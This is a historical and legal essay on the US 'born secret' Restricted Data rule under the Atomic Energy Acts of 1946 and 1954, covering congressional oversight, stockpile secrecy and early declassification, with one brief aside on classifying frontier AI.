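# The "born secret" rule for atomic information, its effect on public debate, and what it suggests for classifying frontier AI

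## What "born secret" means in law

In United States law, information is "born secret" (or "born classified") if it is secret as soon as it exists, without any official deciding so. Only information about nuclear weapons and nuclear energy has this status. Other information becomes secret only when an official with the right authority marks it secret, so an Army engineer's memo on tank armor is open until then. But if a physics student works out from textbooks how an atomic bomb could detonate, the calculation may be secret as the student writes it, even if nobody in government ever learns of it.

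The rule dates from the U.S. Congress's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which became law about a year after the bombing of Hiroshima. Congress rewrote the law in 1954 but kept the rule, which is still in force. The legal name for the secret information is Restricted Data. Congress gave control of it to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a five-member civilian body that ran the country's nuclear programs from 1947 to 1975. The Department of Energy now holds the AEC's classification powers. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, a committee of senators and representatives that existed from 1946 to 1977, oversaw the AEC and had access to secret information.

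### What counts as Restricted Data

Section 11y of the U.S. Congress's *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* (2024 text) now defines Restricted Data as "all data concerning" three subjects. The first is the "design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons". The second is "the production of special nuclear material", meaning plutonium and uranium enriched in the isotopes 233 or 235, which can fuel a bomb. The third is "the use of special nuclear material in the production of energy", which includes civilian reactors. The only exceptions are data that officials have declassified or moved into another category.

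The Act's definition of "design" widens the part about weapons. It covers the research and development data behind a blueprint as well as the blueprint itself, and research and development includes "theoretical analysis", so a student's calculations can qualify. The definition of "atomic weapon" excludes the means of carrying the weapon where the two are separable, so the Act covers a missile's warhead but not its engine.

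For public debate, the most important word is probably "utilization", because how a country uses its weapons includes how many it has, where it keeps them and how powerful they are. The Act therefore covers more than physics. The Department of Energy reads the word in roughly this way. Its rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), list specific weapon deployments, yields and capabilities among the subjects presumed to be Restricted Data, along with detailed bomb designs and the critical steps in making nuclear materials. The department presumes that totals for its stocks of special nuclear material are unclassified, but only where they do not reveal the size of the weapons stockpile. A legislator who wants to argue that the country has too many bombs, or has put them in the wrong places, needs this information far more than the physics.

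The department now classifies less than the statute's definition covers. It presumes that basic science is unclassified, along with most information on civilian power reactors, the generic effects of nuclear weapons, the time and place of U.S. nuclear tests, and anything that bears solely on health, safety or the environment. Much of this material, especially reactor technology, would be secret under the wording of the definition alone. Officials can depart from these presumptions in a particular case.

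### How it differs from ordinary classification

The ordinary classification system rests on executive orders, which presidents issue on their own authority. Franklin Roosevelt signed the first in March 1940, according to the *History of Classification and Declassification* (1996) by the Energy Department's Office of Nuclear and National Security Information. The current one is Executive Order 13526, which Barack Obama signed in 2009. FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 1*, a reference page on freedom-of-information law, lists the order's four conditions for classifying information. An official with classification authority must make the decision. The government must own or control the information, or have produced or commissioned it. The information must belong to one of the categories in the order. And the official must determine that its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security.

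Arvin Quist, who wrote a multi-volume study of American security classification, explains in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* that information within the definition of Restricted Data belongs to that category from its origin, without anyone having to classify it. He says the reason was that a new discovery about atomic energy might matter so much to national security that it had to be controlled immediately. Because Congress set the category's scope when it wrote the definition, officials can remove information from the category but cannot add to it.

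The actual procedure is less absolute. Under the department's rules, new information within the definition is presumed secret until the director of its Office of Classification makes an "initial determination". The director asks whether unauthorized release would pose an undue risk to the common defense and security, and weighs seven criteria. Some concern harm, such as help to a hostile state or a terrorist group that wants a bomb. Others can favor openness, such as whether knowledgeable observers already know the information and how much it matters to public discussion and education. If significant doubt remains, the director cannot classify the information. No one may use classification to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, or to spare an agency embarrassment.

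Quist, writing about the 1998 version of these rules, doubted that the Act allows officials so much discretion. If Congress has already made the information secret, officials are actually deciding whether to declassify it at once. This affects how secure the safeguards are, because the definition is in a statute, which only Congress can change, while the seven criteria and the ban on using classification to hide embarrassment are in regulations. In 2026 the department published a direct final rule, *Zero-Based Regulating*, to put conditional expiry dates on regulations in 29 parts of its rulebook, including the part on nuclear classification. If those regulations lapsed, the definition would remain in force without the safeguards.

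The definition also applies regardless of who produced or owns the information. Quist notes that, oddly, a person could originate Restricted Data and then have no right to possess it for lack of a security clearance. Congress restricted passing such information to people without authorization, but did not forbid anyone to work it out. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can determine that privately generated information is Restricted Data. They must do so in writing and publish a notice, which need not reveal any details. A Secretary first used this procedure in 2001. The definition covers even other countries' nuclear secrets, so Congress allowed the department and the Director of National Intelligence to jointly move data on foreign nuclear programs into a category that intelligence agencies handle more easily.

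Restricted Data then stays secret until someone decides to release it. Section 142 of the Act, as now codified, directs the AEC (now the Department of Energy) to determine "from time to time" which data it can publish without "undue risk to the common defense and security". Under the 1946 test, the AEC had to find that publication would not adversely affect defense and security at all. Congress loosened the test in 1954 so that officials could release data despite some risk.

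Information classified under an executive order can carry a date on which it becomes open, but the department's rules prohibit automatic declassification of anything that contains Restricted Data. A leak does not end the secrecy either, although the department will consider declassifying a fact after a sufficiently credible disclosure. Until the department declassifies it, people with access to Restricted Data must not confirm or expand on what has appeared in print, even though they are best able to say whether it is accurate.

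### Formerly Restricted Data

Despite its name, Formerly Restricted Data is still classified, according to the Department of Energy's glossary. Under the 1946 law, anyone who handled Restricted Data needed clearance from the AEC, and the background investigations took so long that some servicemen's enlistments ended before they were cleared, according to the Office of Nuclear and National Security Information. To solve this problem, Congress in 1954 allowed the AEC and the Department of Defense to jointly remove information from the Restricted Data category if it related primarily to the military use of atomic weapons. The armed forces could then protect it much like other defense information and give access to people with ordinary military clearances.

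Formerly Restricted Data is also born secret, because information has to be Restricted Data first. Both departments must agree to release it, and under the U.S. Code the president decides if they disagree. Deployments and yields are mostly matters of military utilization, so releasing some of the facts most useful in an argument about nuclear strategy requires the consent of two departments, one of which uses the weapons.

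All these names describe categories, which are the legal grounds for keeping information secret. Classified information also has a level (Confidential, Secret or Top Secret), which reflects how much damage its release would do. Two documents can both be marked Secret, one because it contains Restricted Data and the other under the executive order alone, and they will follow different rules for access and release.

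### Penalties and court orders

An executive order mainly binds the government and those who work for it, but a statute such as the Atomic Energy Act applies to everyone. The Act's main criminal provisions depend heavily on what the person intended or had reason to believe. Until 1969, the most serious of them carried the death penalty.

| Conduct | Who can commit it | Required state of mind | Maximum penalty |
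|---|---|---|---|
| Communicating Restricted Data | Anyone who has it, lawfully or not | Intent to injure the United States or to secure an advantage to a foreign nation | Life in prison, a $100,000 fine, or both |
| Communicating Restricted Data | Anyone who has it, lawfully or not | Reason to believe that someone will use it for either purpose | Ten years in prison, a $50,000 fine, or both |
| Acquiring Restricted Data | Anyone | Intent to injure the United States or to secure an advantage to a foreign nation | Life in prison, a $100,000 fine, or both |
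| Disclosing Restricted Data to an unauthorized person | Present and former officials, service members, contractors, licensees and their employees | Knowledge, or reason to believe, that the data are Restricted Data and the recipient lacks authorization | A $12,500 fine |

The offense with the lowest penalty requires no intent to harm the country and no reason to expect harm. It is aimed at insiders, although the U.S. Code extends it to people who conspire to communicate or receive the data. A student who shows a calculation to a friend does not seem to commit any of these crimes if the student has no wish to help a foreign power and no reason to think that the friend will. A magazine that prints a bomb design is at greater risk, because its publisher knows that foreign governments can read it, and a prosecutor could argue that this knowledge amounts to "reason to believe".

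The government can also act before a violation occurs. Section 232 of the Act lets the Attorney General ask a court to forbid acts that a person "is about to engage in" if they would violate the Act or the regulations and orders under it. Against a publisher, such an order is a prior restraint, a ban on publication in advance, which American courts very rarely allow. Section 232 has no intent requirement, but the government must still identify a provision that the publication would violate, and the one that applies to private authors requires "reason to believe". The government has no matching power over information classified by executive order. The rule on *Violations* (1983) from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, provides for injunctions against breaches of the Act, but for executive-order information it refers only to the requirements and sanctions of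 the order itself.

### A phrase that is not in the statute

Congress never wrote "born secret" or "born classified" into the Act, or called Restricted Data "classified". Quist infers the status from the provisions on declassification, since only classified information can be declassified. The Energy Department has long read the law the same way and applies it to everyone. Whether the rule can bind private citizens who never had access to government secrets remains in dispute, because the only lawsuit to test it, against *The Progressive* magazine in 1979, ended without a final ruling.

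The Act also contains aims that are hard to reconcile with its definition of Restricted Data. In section 141 Congress made it policy to encourage the spread of scientific and technical information, partly for the sake of "public understanding", a phrase it added in 1954. Elsewhere it called for a program of administration that would keep Congress "currently informed". But much of what the public and its representatives would need to understand is Restricted Data. Whether to build a more powerful bomb, how many to keep, and how much radioactive fallout from tests people should have to accept are only partly technical questions. The answers also depend on what people value and whose safety counts, and a democracy normally settles such questions in the open. If a government treated any other technology this way, including the most capable AI models, it would face the same problem of how to make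 these decisions when the facts they depend on are secret.

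## How the 1946 Act came to control information, 1939–1948

### The physicists' own censorship

American physicists began to keep atomic research secret six years before Congress required it. In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found that neutrons split the uranium nucleus. Within months, experiments indicated that each split released two or three more neutrons, so a chain reaction, and perhaps a bomb, was possible. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then at Columbia University, feared that Germany would build a bomb first. From February 1939 he urged colleagues in America, Britain and France to hold back their results. According to Quist, the attempt failed that year because of poor communication with Frédéric Joliot, who led the French research, and because the Americans could not agree.

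The government let scientists decide which fission research to keep secret. At an April 1940 meeting of a federal advisory committee on uranium, an admiral suggested that the scientists impose whatever censorship they thought necessary. By June the physicist Gregory Breit had organized a system through the National Research Council, a scientific body. A committee read papers on fission before publication and sent the sensitive ones to only a few researchers. Authors could publish later under the original date, so they would not lose credit for a discovery.

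This restraint succeeded at least once. The kind of reactor the physicists had in mind needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many of them. One of the withheld papers reported a measurement showing that graphite would work very well. German scientists measured the same property, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. Quist thinks the German program might have gone quite differently if its scientists had seen the American result. But the advantage depended on a German mistake, and carefully repeating the experiment would have ended it.

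A Soviet physicist also learned from the censorship itself that there was something to hide. Early in 1942 Georgy Flyorov searched American and British journals for responses to a discovery that he and a colleague had made, after a referee had advised against giving them a Stalin Prize because foreign scientists seemed uninterested. He found nothing on fission, and Fermi, Szilard, Teller and other leading physicists no longer appeared in print. He concluded that the United States had made the research secret, and he wrote to Stalin that the Soviet Union must lose no time in building a uranium bomb. That October Igor Kurchatov agreed to lead a Soviet bomb project, though it is hard to say how much the letter contributed to that decision.

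The physicists' scheme was narrower than what followed. It covered papers on one subject, mainly to keep them from one enemy, and everyone involved expected to publish them eventually.

### The Manhattan Project

In June 1940 President Roosevelt approved the creation of the National Defense Research Committee, through which civilian scientists worked on weapons. Its members adopted compartmentalization, a rule that each person receives only the secret information needed for their task. Quist finds that scientific administrators were the first to impose this rule, to convince the armed forces that academics could keep secrets. People often attribute it to General Leslie Groves, who later ran the Manhattan Project, the wartime program to build the atomic bomb.

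Groves then enforced it more strictly. His staff divided up production blueprints and spread orders for raw materials among many suppliers, so that no outsider could work out the purpose. He did not tell even his leading scientists about the whole project, because he thought they would get drawn into other interesting problems and neglect their own work. His deputy, Kenneth Nichols, recalled saying in 1950 that a project of this kind needed secrecy "to avoid interference with any such command". Quist takes this as a sign that Groves may also have wanted protection from interference, not only from spies, which would mean that secrecy was already being used to shield the program from other Americans.

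Szilard told a Senate committee in December 1945 that compartmentalization had delayed the American bomb by a year or more. He said American scientists should have realized in the fall of 1940 that they could produce enough light uranium (uranium-235) for bombs. They didn't, because nobody was allowed to combine the separate findings, and British scientists had to point it out in mid-1941. Otherwise, he thought, the United States would most likely have had bombs before the invasion of Europe. Szilard had resented the rules for years, and his claim about what would have happened without them can't be checked. But Quist also believes that secretiveness probably caused a significant delay, and he holds two men responsible, including Breit, who had organized the censorship of papers.

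Other stories of harm from secrecy are weaker. Harold Urey, a chemist on the project, told senators that staff at a plant in Oak Ridge learned of the danger of an accidental chain reaction only because a scientist from Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory, happened to visit. But later measurements showed that the plant's original equipment would have been safe.

The system kept the public uninformed extremely well. The day before the bombing of Hiroshima, most Americans had no idea that their government was building an atomic bomb, although the project had plants and laboratories in about a dozen states. Barely twenty officials had formal access to information from every part of it. Secrecy worked less well against physicists and the Soviet government. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, told senators in late 1945 that a year earlier every physicist in the country had probably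 known what his laboratory was doing, and the Soviet government had spies. Secrecy was most effective against people who knew little physics and had no inside sources, including nearly all voters and most of Congress.

The project also gave the later law its starting point. Everything about it was secret, including its existence, unless someone decided otherwise.

### McMahon's first bill

At first the government described the secrecy as provisional. In his announcement of the bomb, excerpted in *Information, Secrecy, and Atomic Energy*, President Truman withheld the technical processes "pending further examination" of ways to protect the world from sudden destruction. In October 1945 he pressed Congress to act quickly. He conceded that restricting scientific communication might seem drastic, but argued that the bomb involved forces "too dangerous to fit into any of our usual concepts".

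Lawyers at the War Department had already drafted a bill, which Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced that month. It would have allowed military officers to hold the top administrative posts and punished security breaches with up to ten years in prison. Scientists from the project's sites in Chicago and Oak Ridge campaigned against it, and it stalled. Their main argument was that there was "no secret to be kept", because Soviet physicists could discover the same facts about nature (Wellerstein, 2012, *A tale of openness and secrecy*). They argued that secrecy might delay the Soviets slightly but would seriously harm American science.

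On December 20, 1945, Senator Brien McMahon introduced a bill much closer to the scientists' view. The draft made no information secret from birth. Its section titled "Dissemination of Information" divided atomic information into two kinds. Basic scientific information, which included theory and "all results capable of accomplishment", was to circulate freely. The bill also favored "maximum liberality" in releasing related technical information, meaning the processes or techniques for achieving those results. But a new atomic energy commission could restrict this second kind for reasons of national security "within the meaning of the Espionage Act", the main law against spying, passed in 1917.

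McMahon's bill gave the government a complete monopoly over fissionable material, such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and over the plants that produced it. This made sense as an alternative to secrecy because Groves himself testified that obtaining the material had been the hardest part of the project, harder than building the bomb from it. Oppenheimer also preferred controlling materials to controlling documents.

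### The rewrite of April 1946

McMahon's committee held hearings and closed meetings for almost four months, and in that time the news hurt the scientists' cause. Reports appeared in January and February 1946 that Soviet spies had targeted atomic projects in the United States and Canada. On February 16 the public learned that Igor Gouzenko had defected in Canada and that the authorities there had arrested 22 people. McMahon called a closed session, where Groves told the senators that Alan Nunn May, a British physicist, had been giving Soviet agents details of the bomb project.

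Groves leaked information about the Canadian spy ring just as the committee was writing the law. *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, a Physics Today review of Wellerstein's book on nuclear secrecy, suggests that Restricted Data might never have existed otherwise. That probably gives one leak too much weight, because the senators had been more worried about security than the scientists were from the beginning. TIME's *The Congress*, a contemporary news report, described them as agreeing that the country should keep the secret, whatever scientists said, and disagreeing only over whether civilians or the military should guard it. Much of the public argument was also about who should guard it, and the lawmakers paid less attention to whether secrecy itself was wise.

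The committee also worried about gaps in the Espionage Act. Secretary of War Robert Patterson told it that the Act did not clearly stop people, even former government employees, from passing on military information unless someone could prove subversive intent. He also said that the Act did not forbid anyone to communicate useful military information "discovered or developed by private persons". The committee had therefore heard about private discoveries before it wrote its definition, but the definition does not mention who produced the information. In 1947 even the Attorney General thought it was open to doubt whether the definition applied to private work.

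In April the committee rewrote the bill. The two versions differed as follows.

| | Draft of December 1945 | Rewrite of April 1946 |
|---|---|---|
| Title of the section | "Dissemination of Information" | "Control of Information" |
| Leading aim | "free dissemination of basic scientific information" | "the paramount objective of assuring the common defense and security" |
| Information that could be secret | Technical information: "the processes or techniques of accomplishing" results | "All data" about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or generating power with it |
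| Who had to act | The commission, to restrict information | The commission, to release it |
| Test | National security, "within the meaning of the Espionage Act" | Publication possible "without adversely affecting the common defense and security" |

The fourth row shows the origin of the born-secret rule. The second draft reversed the default in the first, so that information stayed secret rather than open if the commission did nothing. The committee offered no broad theory to justify this change. The wartime project had already classified everything on these subjects, and the new definition continued that practice.

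The senators had a better reason for giving up the distinction between science and technique. W. H. Davis, a witness, told them in January that basic knowledge and practical know-how "run into one another in indescribable confusion". For example, plutonium's ability to sustain a chain reaction is a fact of nature. So is the amount needed to make a bomb, which is also one of the first things a bomb designer needs to know. Civilian and military uses overlapped as well. Senator Johnson said that every physicist he could remember hearing had called the two inseparable, since a country that produced plutonium for power was most of the way to a weapon. This helps explain why the definition covered power reactors.

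Even though the line between safe and dangerous information was blurred, Congress could have left information open until officials identified it as dangerous. The Manhattan Project was then drawing that line topic by topic, and had a guide for doing so by the end of March. Congress instead made information secret until officials identified it as safe, which put the burden of doubtful cases on anyone who wanted to publish or to know.

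The committee did not believe secrecy would work for long. Its report to the Senate called the country's atomic secrets largely "secrets of nature" that other nations could and would discover, and added that "the book of nature is open to careful, painstaking readers the world over". The committee expected secrecy to give temporary protection that grew weaker every day, so it thought the country also needed vigorous research. The scientists had made almost the same argument, but the senators drew a different conclusion because they thought a temporary advantage was worth having. However, they put no time limit on the secrecy meant to secure it.

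### The House and the final law

The Senate passed the bill by unanimous voice vote on June 1, 1946. In the House, conservatives attacked it as a liberal plot to hand the bomb to the Soviet Union. They proposed to forbid declassifying military information, require a unanimous commission vote for any release, introduce a death penalty for disclosing Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States, and keep the whole project under military control for five more years. Representative Helen Gahagan Douglas, who sponsored the bill in the House, replied that America's advantage in weapons could only be temporary, but that the bill could preserve its lead in research.

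Supporters defeated most of these amendments on the floor or removed them in negotiations with the Senate, but often by small margins. A motion to send the bill back to committee came within nine votes of succeeding. The death penalty survived, as did a requirement that the FBI investigate employees with access to the secret information. *Liminal 1946* (2013), a post on the history blog Restricted Data, lists that requirement among the House's main changes. The House passed the bill by 265 votes to 79 on July 20, and Truman signed it on August 1.

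In December, Congress had been choosing between free science and limited controls. By July, the moderate side of the debate was McMahon's committee, which was defending a bill that made a whole field of knowledge secret.

Secrecy also limited what Congress knew when it wrote the law. The Act stopped the United States from sharing atomic information with its allies, but the senators wrote it without having seen the Quebec Agreement, a secret agreement on nuclear cooperation that Roosevelt had signed with Britain in 1943. McMahon, the Act's sponsor, told Winston Churchill in 1952, "If we had seen this Agreement, there would have been no McMahon Act." He may have exaggerated, since he was talking to a British prime minister with a grievance.

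The final text kept some of the earlier draft's spirit. Congress stated that the effect of civilian atomic energy on society, the economy and politics "cannot now be determined" and that any legislation would need revision from time to time. It told the commission to encourage the spread of scientific and technical information, so far as defense and security allowed. These were principles for officials to weigh, and they gave nobody outside the government a right to any particular fact.

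### How information first came out

The first large release came before the law. On August 11, 1945, two days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the government published a technical history of the project by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. Quist, in *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information*, sets out the rules that Smyth and Richard Tolman, a scientific adviser to Groves, used to decide what could go into it. Each piece of information had to pass three tests:

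1. It was important for a reasonable understanding of the project, or of real use to American scientists.
2. Competent scientists generally knew it already, or could deduce it from what they knew and the fact that the bomb worked.
3. It had no real bearing on bomb production, or about 15 competent scientists could discover it in a good college laboratory within a year.

The Smyth report told the public far more than it had known a week earlier, but it also set limits on disclosure. Wellerstein notes that the report barely mentioned the chemistry of plutonium, was deliberately vague about how to assemble a bomb, and was partly meant to show the project's scientists what they could safely discuss.

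In November 1945 Groves asked Tolman to propose a more general policy. Tolman's committee of seven scientists, including Oppenheimer and Urey, doubted that concealing science could make the country safer in the long term. They accepted that there might be good reasons for close control if war was likely within five or ten years, but warned that such control "would weaken us disastrously for the future", perhaps twenty years later. They sorted topics into those the government could release at once, those it might release and those it should keep secret. Truman approved the policy, and the AEC kept it when it took over from the Army in January 1947.

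The committee listed eight considerations in favor of release. Six concerned the advancement of science or technology, and two concerned information that outsiders already had or could easily obtain. None was that citizens might need information to judge what their government was doing. The committee also listed harm to military security, to the country's position in international discussions, and to its patents as considerations against release. The scientists were unusually liberal about secrecy, but they wanted to release scientific information, and the policy reflected that.

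Release was also slow. A laboratory director and an expert reviewer had to examine each document. The Army insisted on keeping secret anything that the guide did not explicitly list as open, until scientists complained. The guide was itself compartmentalized, so reviewers received only the parts that concerned their own fields. The project declassified about 500 documents in 1946. In 1947 reviewers examined about 1,200 and recommended more than 1,000 of them for release. The two years' total was less than 1 percent of the hundreds of thousands of documents that the wartime project had produced. Since reviewers passed most of what they saw, the main obstacle was the need to review every document before release, although laboratories may have submitted only those they expected to pass.

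Nine physicists and chemists at the University of Pennsylvania, none of whom had worked on the bomb, used the Smyth report and published papers to write a book on how it worked. They wanted to show that scientific secrecy was futile. When they submitted the manuscript for review in 1946, officials found that one chapter described compressing a bomb's core by implosion, the method Los Alamos had used for the Nagasaki weapon and whose name was itself secret.

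The new director of Los Alamos, Norris Bradbury, saw at once that if the government asked the authors to delete a specific passage, it would confirm that the passage was right. He advised the War Department to say only that the manuscript involved no project work. Groves insisted on removing the section, and the authors agreed. They had submitted the book voluntarily, and Wellerstein thinks they would probably have faced no penalty if they had simply published it. A few months later the new Act made that much less certain.

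The AEC began cautiously, first opening a few subjects such as radiation instruments, particle accelerators and medical research. In the spring of 1948 Louis Ridenour, a dean at the University of Illinois who had campaigned for McMahon's bill, wrote an angry letter to the AEC's chairman, David Lilienthal. Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield* reports that he accused the commission of avoiding anything "unpalatable to ultraconservative members of the Congress or of the armed forces". If he was right, the AEC was withholding, for political reasons, information that the law allowed it to release.

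In August 1948 the AEC went further and lifted restrictions on mathematics, on all instruments, and on research in the physical and biological sciences that did not involve fission, weapons or the properties of elements above atomic number 90. Uranium is element 92 and plutonium 94, so nobody could work openly on either or develop a reactor outside the secret program. Implosion stayed secret until 1951, when the government declassified the technique, which the Soviet Union had already mastered, to use as evidence in the spying trial of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg.

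In 1948 the AEC made another change, this time for the armed forces. It put certain information about the military use of atomic weapons into a separate category that people with ordinary military clearances could see. Congress later did much the same with Formerly Restricted Data. The two changes gave scientists and officers some of what they needed, but did not make public how many bombs the country had or how it planned to use them.

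## What Congress was allowed to know, 1947–1977

Congress paid for the first atomic bombs, but most of its members did not know the project existed. Pry (2010), in *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the United States*, counts seven congressional leaders who knew and agreed to hide the cost in the Army's budget. They told colleagues on the appropriations committees not to question certain items. Senator Millard Tydings recalled in 1947 that General George Marshall had once asked his committee for a billion dollars and requested that members not ask what it was for, and that they had responded by asking whether a billion would be enough.

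After the war Congress wanted a more regular arrangement, and in the Act of 1946 it created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. This gave eighteen of its 531 members a legal right to learn what the AEC was doing, and the other 513 depended on them for that information.

### How the Joint Committee worked

The committee had nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five from one party in each group. The leaders of each house mostly appointed senior legislators, including some who also sat on the armed services and foreign relations committees. Members could serve indefinitely. The committee had about 20 staff, twice as many as most committees could then employ.

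The Act required the AEC to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" of its activities, and required each house to send the committee every bill that dealt mainly with atomic energy. No other permanent joint committee in modern times has had the power to write legislation, according to *9/11 Commission Recommendations* (2004), a Congressional Research Service history of the committee written for legislators considering a similar one for intelligence. Usually a House committee and a Senate committee draft separate bills, and a conference of members from both houses settles the differences. The Joint Committee instead sent the same bill to both houses, and if they amended it differently, its own members made up the conference. Between 1958 and 1977, only four of the AEC's annual authorization bills needed a conference.

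From 1951 the committee could also object to some of the AEC's decisions before they took effect. For example, the AEC had to submit any plan to exchange Restricted Data with another country to the committee and wait 30 days. Congress later extended this procedure to other matters, including some classification decisions.

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy took secret testimony in closed session, so outsiders learned little about its reasoning. When it was about to discuss atomic relations with Britain and Canada in July 1949, the Northern Advocate's *U.K Canada And A-Bomb* (1949), a New Zealand newspaper report, could report only that most members were "understood to be opposed" to giving other countries the information. The committee's rules excluded even members of the Armed Services committees from its closed hearings. Senator Stuart Symington complained about this when he opened one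 of its hearings in the 1970s. He thought the resulting lack of coordination had cost taxpayers at least several billion dollars.

When an atomic energy bill reached the floor, most members could accept or reject the committee's judgment but couldn't check the secret evidence behind it. They also rarely saw the committee disagree with itself. Representative Craig Hosmer, a committee member, said in 1960 that the committee made every effort to write reports all its members could accept, and published separate views only when they differed on something fundamental. Legislators often learn the arguments from a committee's dissenters, so this practice probably reduced debate even on matters that weren't secret.

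The House Appropriations Committee was an exception. It regarded the Joint Committee as an irresponsible newcomer and fought it over the AEC's budget. Once, the Joint Committee got a compromise only by keeping the Senate in session until dawn. So members who knew few of the program's secrets could still contest its cost.

### The number of bombs

The size of the stockpile, which was Restricted Data, is the clearest example of what this system allowed Congress to know. The United States had nine weapons while Congress was debating the Act in 1946, according to an opening statement at a 2022 U.S. Senate hearing, and in April 1947 it had no fully assembled bombs.

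Brien McMahon, who had sponsored the Act, became chairman of the Joint Committee in January 1949. That month he told the Economic Club of Detroit that he did not know how many bombs the country had or how fast it was making them, although he had sat on the committee since it began. Only the AEC's commissioners, senior military men and a few others knew, he said in *Address by Senator Brien McMahon* (1949). The speech was largely forgotten until the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) drew attention to a newly found copy.

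The law did not keep the number from McMahon, who called the committee "indisputably" entitled to it. He doubted whether the 18 members should ask for it, because each additional person who knew it made a leak more likely. He was proud that the committee had never had a security leak. His speech strongly suggests that the members had chosen not to know the number, at least until then.

McMahon thought this made it very hard for Congress to do its job. The Constitution gives Congress the power to raise armies and maintain a navy, but he said it had bought a defense package "sight unseen" when it came to atomic weapons. The country had invested more than $3 billion in them. The defense budget for 1949 was $15.6 billion, and Congress was arguing about a 65,000-ton aircraft carrier, an air force of 70 groups and universal military training. The country might need less of all this if the atomic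 stockpile was large, and more if it was small. Members were voting on these requests, and on the taxes to pay for them, without knowing which was true. McMahon gave a copy of the speech to an FBI official, who reported that the senator felt the country was "pouring money down a rat hole" and that he would have to account for it.

McMahon also argued that the number of bombs was an unusual thing to keep secret. He distinguished it from the existence of the bomb, which the whole world knew about after Hiroshima, and from its design, which he thought no patriotic American would want to publish. The government published comparable numbers for other weapons, including that it had around 20 aircraft carriers ready for service and expected to own about 90 B-36 bombers by the end of 1950. He said the country had never before tried to conceal production figures on this scale in peacetime.

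He then considered telling only the Joint Committee, but found this would not solve the problem. Of Michigan's two senators, Arthur Vandenberg was on the committee and Homer Ferguson was not. McMahon asked whether Ferguson would be justified in raising taxes or cutting the armed forces purely because Vandenberg said so. If Ferguson had to make up his own mind, he needed the number too. The public also needed it to judge whether the AEC was doing its work and McMahon was supervising it properly.

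The case against disclosure was not weak either, he said, and he set it out at some length:

- Other countries would learn how much money, labor and material they needed to match the American program.
- An enemy would find a known number of bombs easier to face than an unknown one, however terrible the number was.
- Any figure short of an overwhelming one might encourage an aggressor.

He countered the last point by suggesting that an enemy might start a war because it underestimated the stockpile, and that disclosure would prevent this. He ended without choosing a side.

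Later official figures, which give 50 weapons for 1948 and 170 for 1949, support both sides of his argument. A legislator who assumed in 1947 or 1948 that the country had hundreds of bombs could have seriously misjudged how many troops and aircraft it needed. But publishing the real number would have shown the Soviet government that the American monopoly was much less formidable than it looked. The case for secrecy was probably strongest when the stockpile was smallest, which was also when Congress was most likely to be misled.

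Outsiders could soon estimate the number fairly well. In March 1950 the magazine *New Republic* put it at 200 to 300, according to a newspaper report headed *"Hush-Hush" in U.S. on H-Bomb*. The official figure for that year is 299. But nobody who knew the actual number was free to confirm the estimate, so a senator could hardly use it to plan a defense budget.

The committee eventually obtained the figures, but other legislators still did not. Symington had been the first Secretary of the Air Force and then a senator on the Armed Services Committee for about 18 years. He also led a Foreign Relations subcommittee, but the military refused to tell its members where American atomic weapons were kept abroad. He sought a seat on the Joint Committee to find out. After joining, he toured Europe with it for six days in the spring of 1971. He later said he had learned more about the true strength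 of American forces there on that tour than in all his years on Armed Services.

In April 1973 he held a closed hearing on the whole arsenal. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy published it, with the secret parts deleted, as *Military Applications of Nuclear Technology* (1973). In his opening statement he said that the country had "some tens of thousands" of nuclear weapons, and he asked what would happen to defense and foreign policy if the appropriate committees, and more generally the public, knew such facts.

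The deletions were rather uneven. General Edward Giller of the AEC said that there were 450 Minuteman II missiles with one warhead each and 550 Minuteman IIIs with three, so any reader could work out their total of 2,100 warheads. The transcript gives the number of Poseidon submarines (31) and of missile tubes on each (16), but not the number of warheads per missile. It also omits the total for the whole stockpile. By this time the original worry about revealing a weak arsenal had clearly lapsed. An exact count might still have helped Soviet planners, but a round total would probably not have helped them much more than "tens of thousands".

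Officials released warhead totals for some early years before the government first published a current one in May 2010. That total was 5,113 as of September 2009, down from a peak of 31,255 in 1967. The Obama administration continued to publish updates. The first Trump administration published one and then stopped in 2019. The Biden administration resumed in October 2021, reporting 3,750 warheads as of September 2020. After another gap, in July 2024, it reported 3,748 as of September 2023. These disclosures did not change the rule that a new total is secret until officials decide to release it. The rule still applies in 2026, so an administration can keep the number from the public by taking no action.

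### The hearings of 1953 and the Act of 1954

In Congress, the first serious criticism of the born-secret rule came from people who wanted to build reactors. By 1953 private companies were pressing for access to the government's nuclear technology, and the Joint Committee held hearings on how to develop atomic power. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), by the House Committee on Government Operations, reproduces much of the testimony.

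J. G. Beckerley, the AEC's director of classification, told the committee that under the 1946 Act information on power reactors was "'born' classified". He said such information could matter to security because a reactor can make material for bombs or propel a warship, and because knowledge of reactors can help an enemy estimate how much bomb material the United States produces. But he thought it pointless to withhold what other countries had already published. He wanted to tell industry more about what a reactor core could do, such as how long its fuel lasted, without explaining exactly how to build one.

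Oscar Ruebhausen, who chaired a New York bar association committee on atomic energy, objected to the principle, calling secrecy in government "the very antithesis of democracy". He argued that democracies reach good decisions by letting many people speak. The country had abandoned this practice for one branch of physics but not for electronics, chemistry or aircraft, although national security depended on all of them. He attributed this to the fright and shock of 1945.

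Ruebhausen said that atomic data were in effect "born secret", and proposed that they should be "born free". Under his plan, information would be open unless it fell within specific categories defined by Congress or the AEC found a positive reason to withhold it. This would have returned the burden of proof to the government, roughly where McMahon's first bill had put it. But his example of a category that Congress might keep secret was data on the manufacture or use of atomic weapons, so even the critic who spoke most directly about democracy would have allowed Congress to leave the number of bombs secret.

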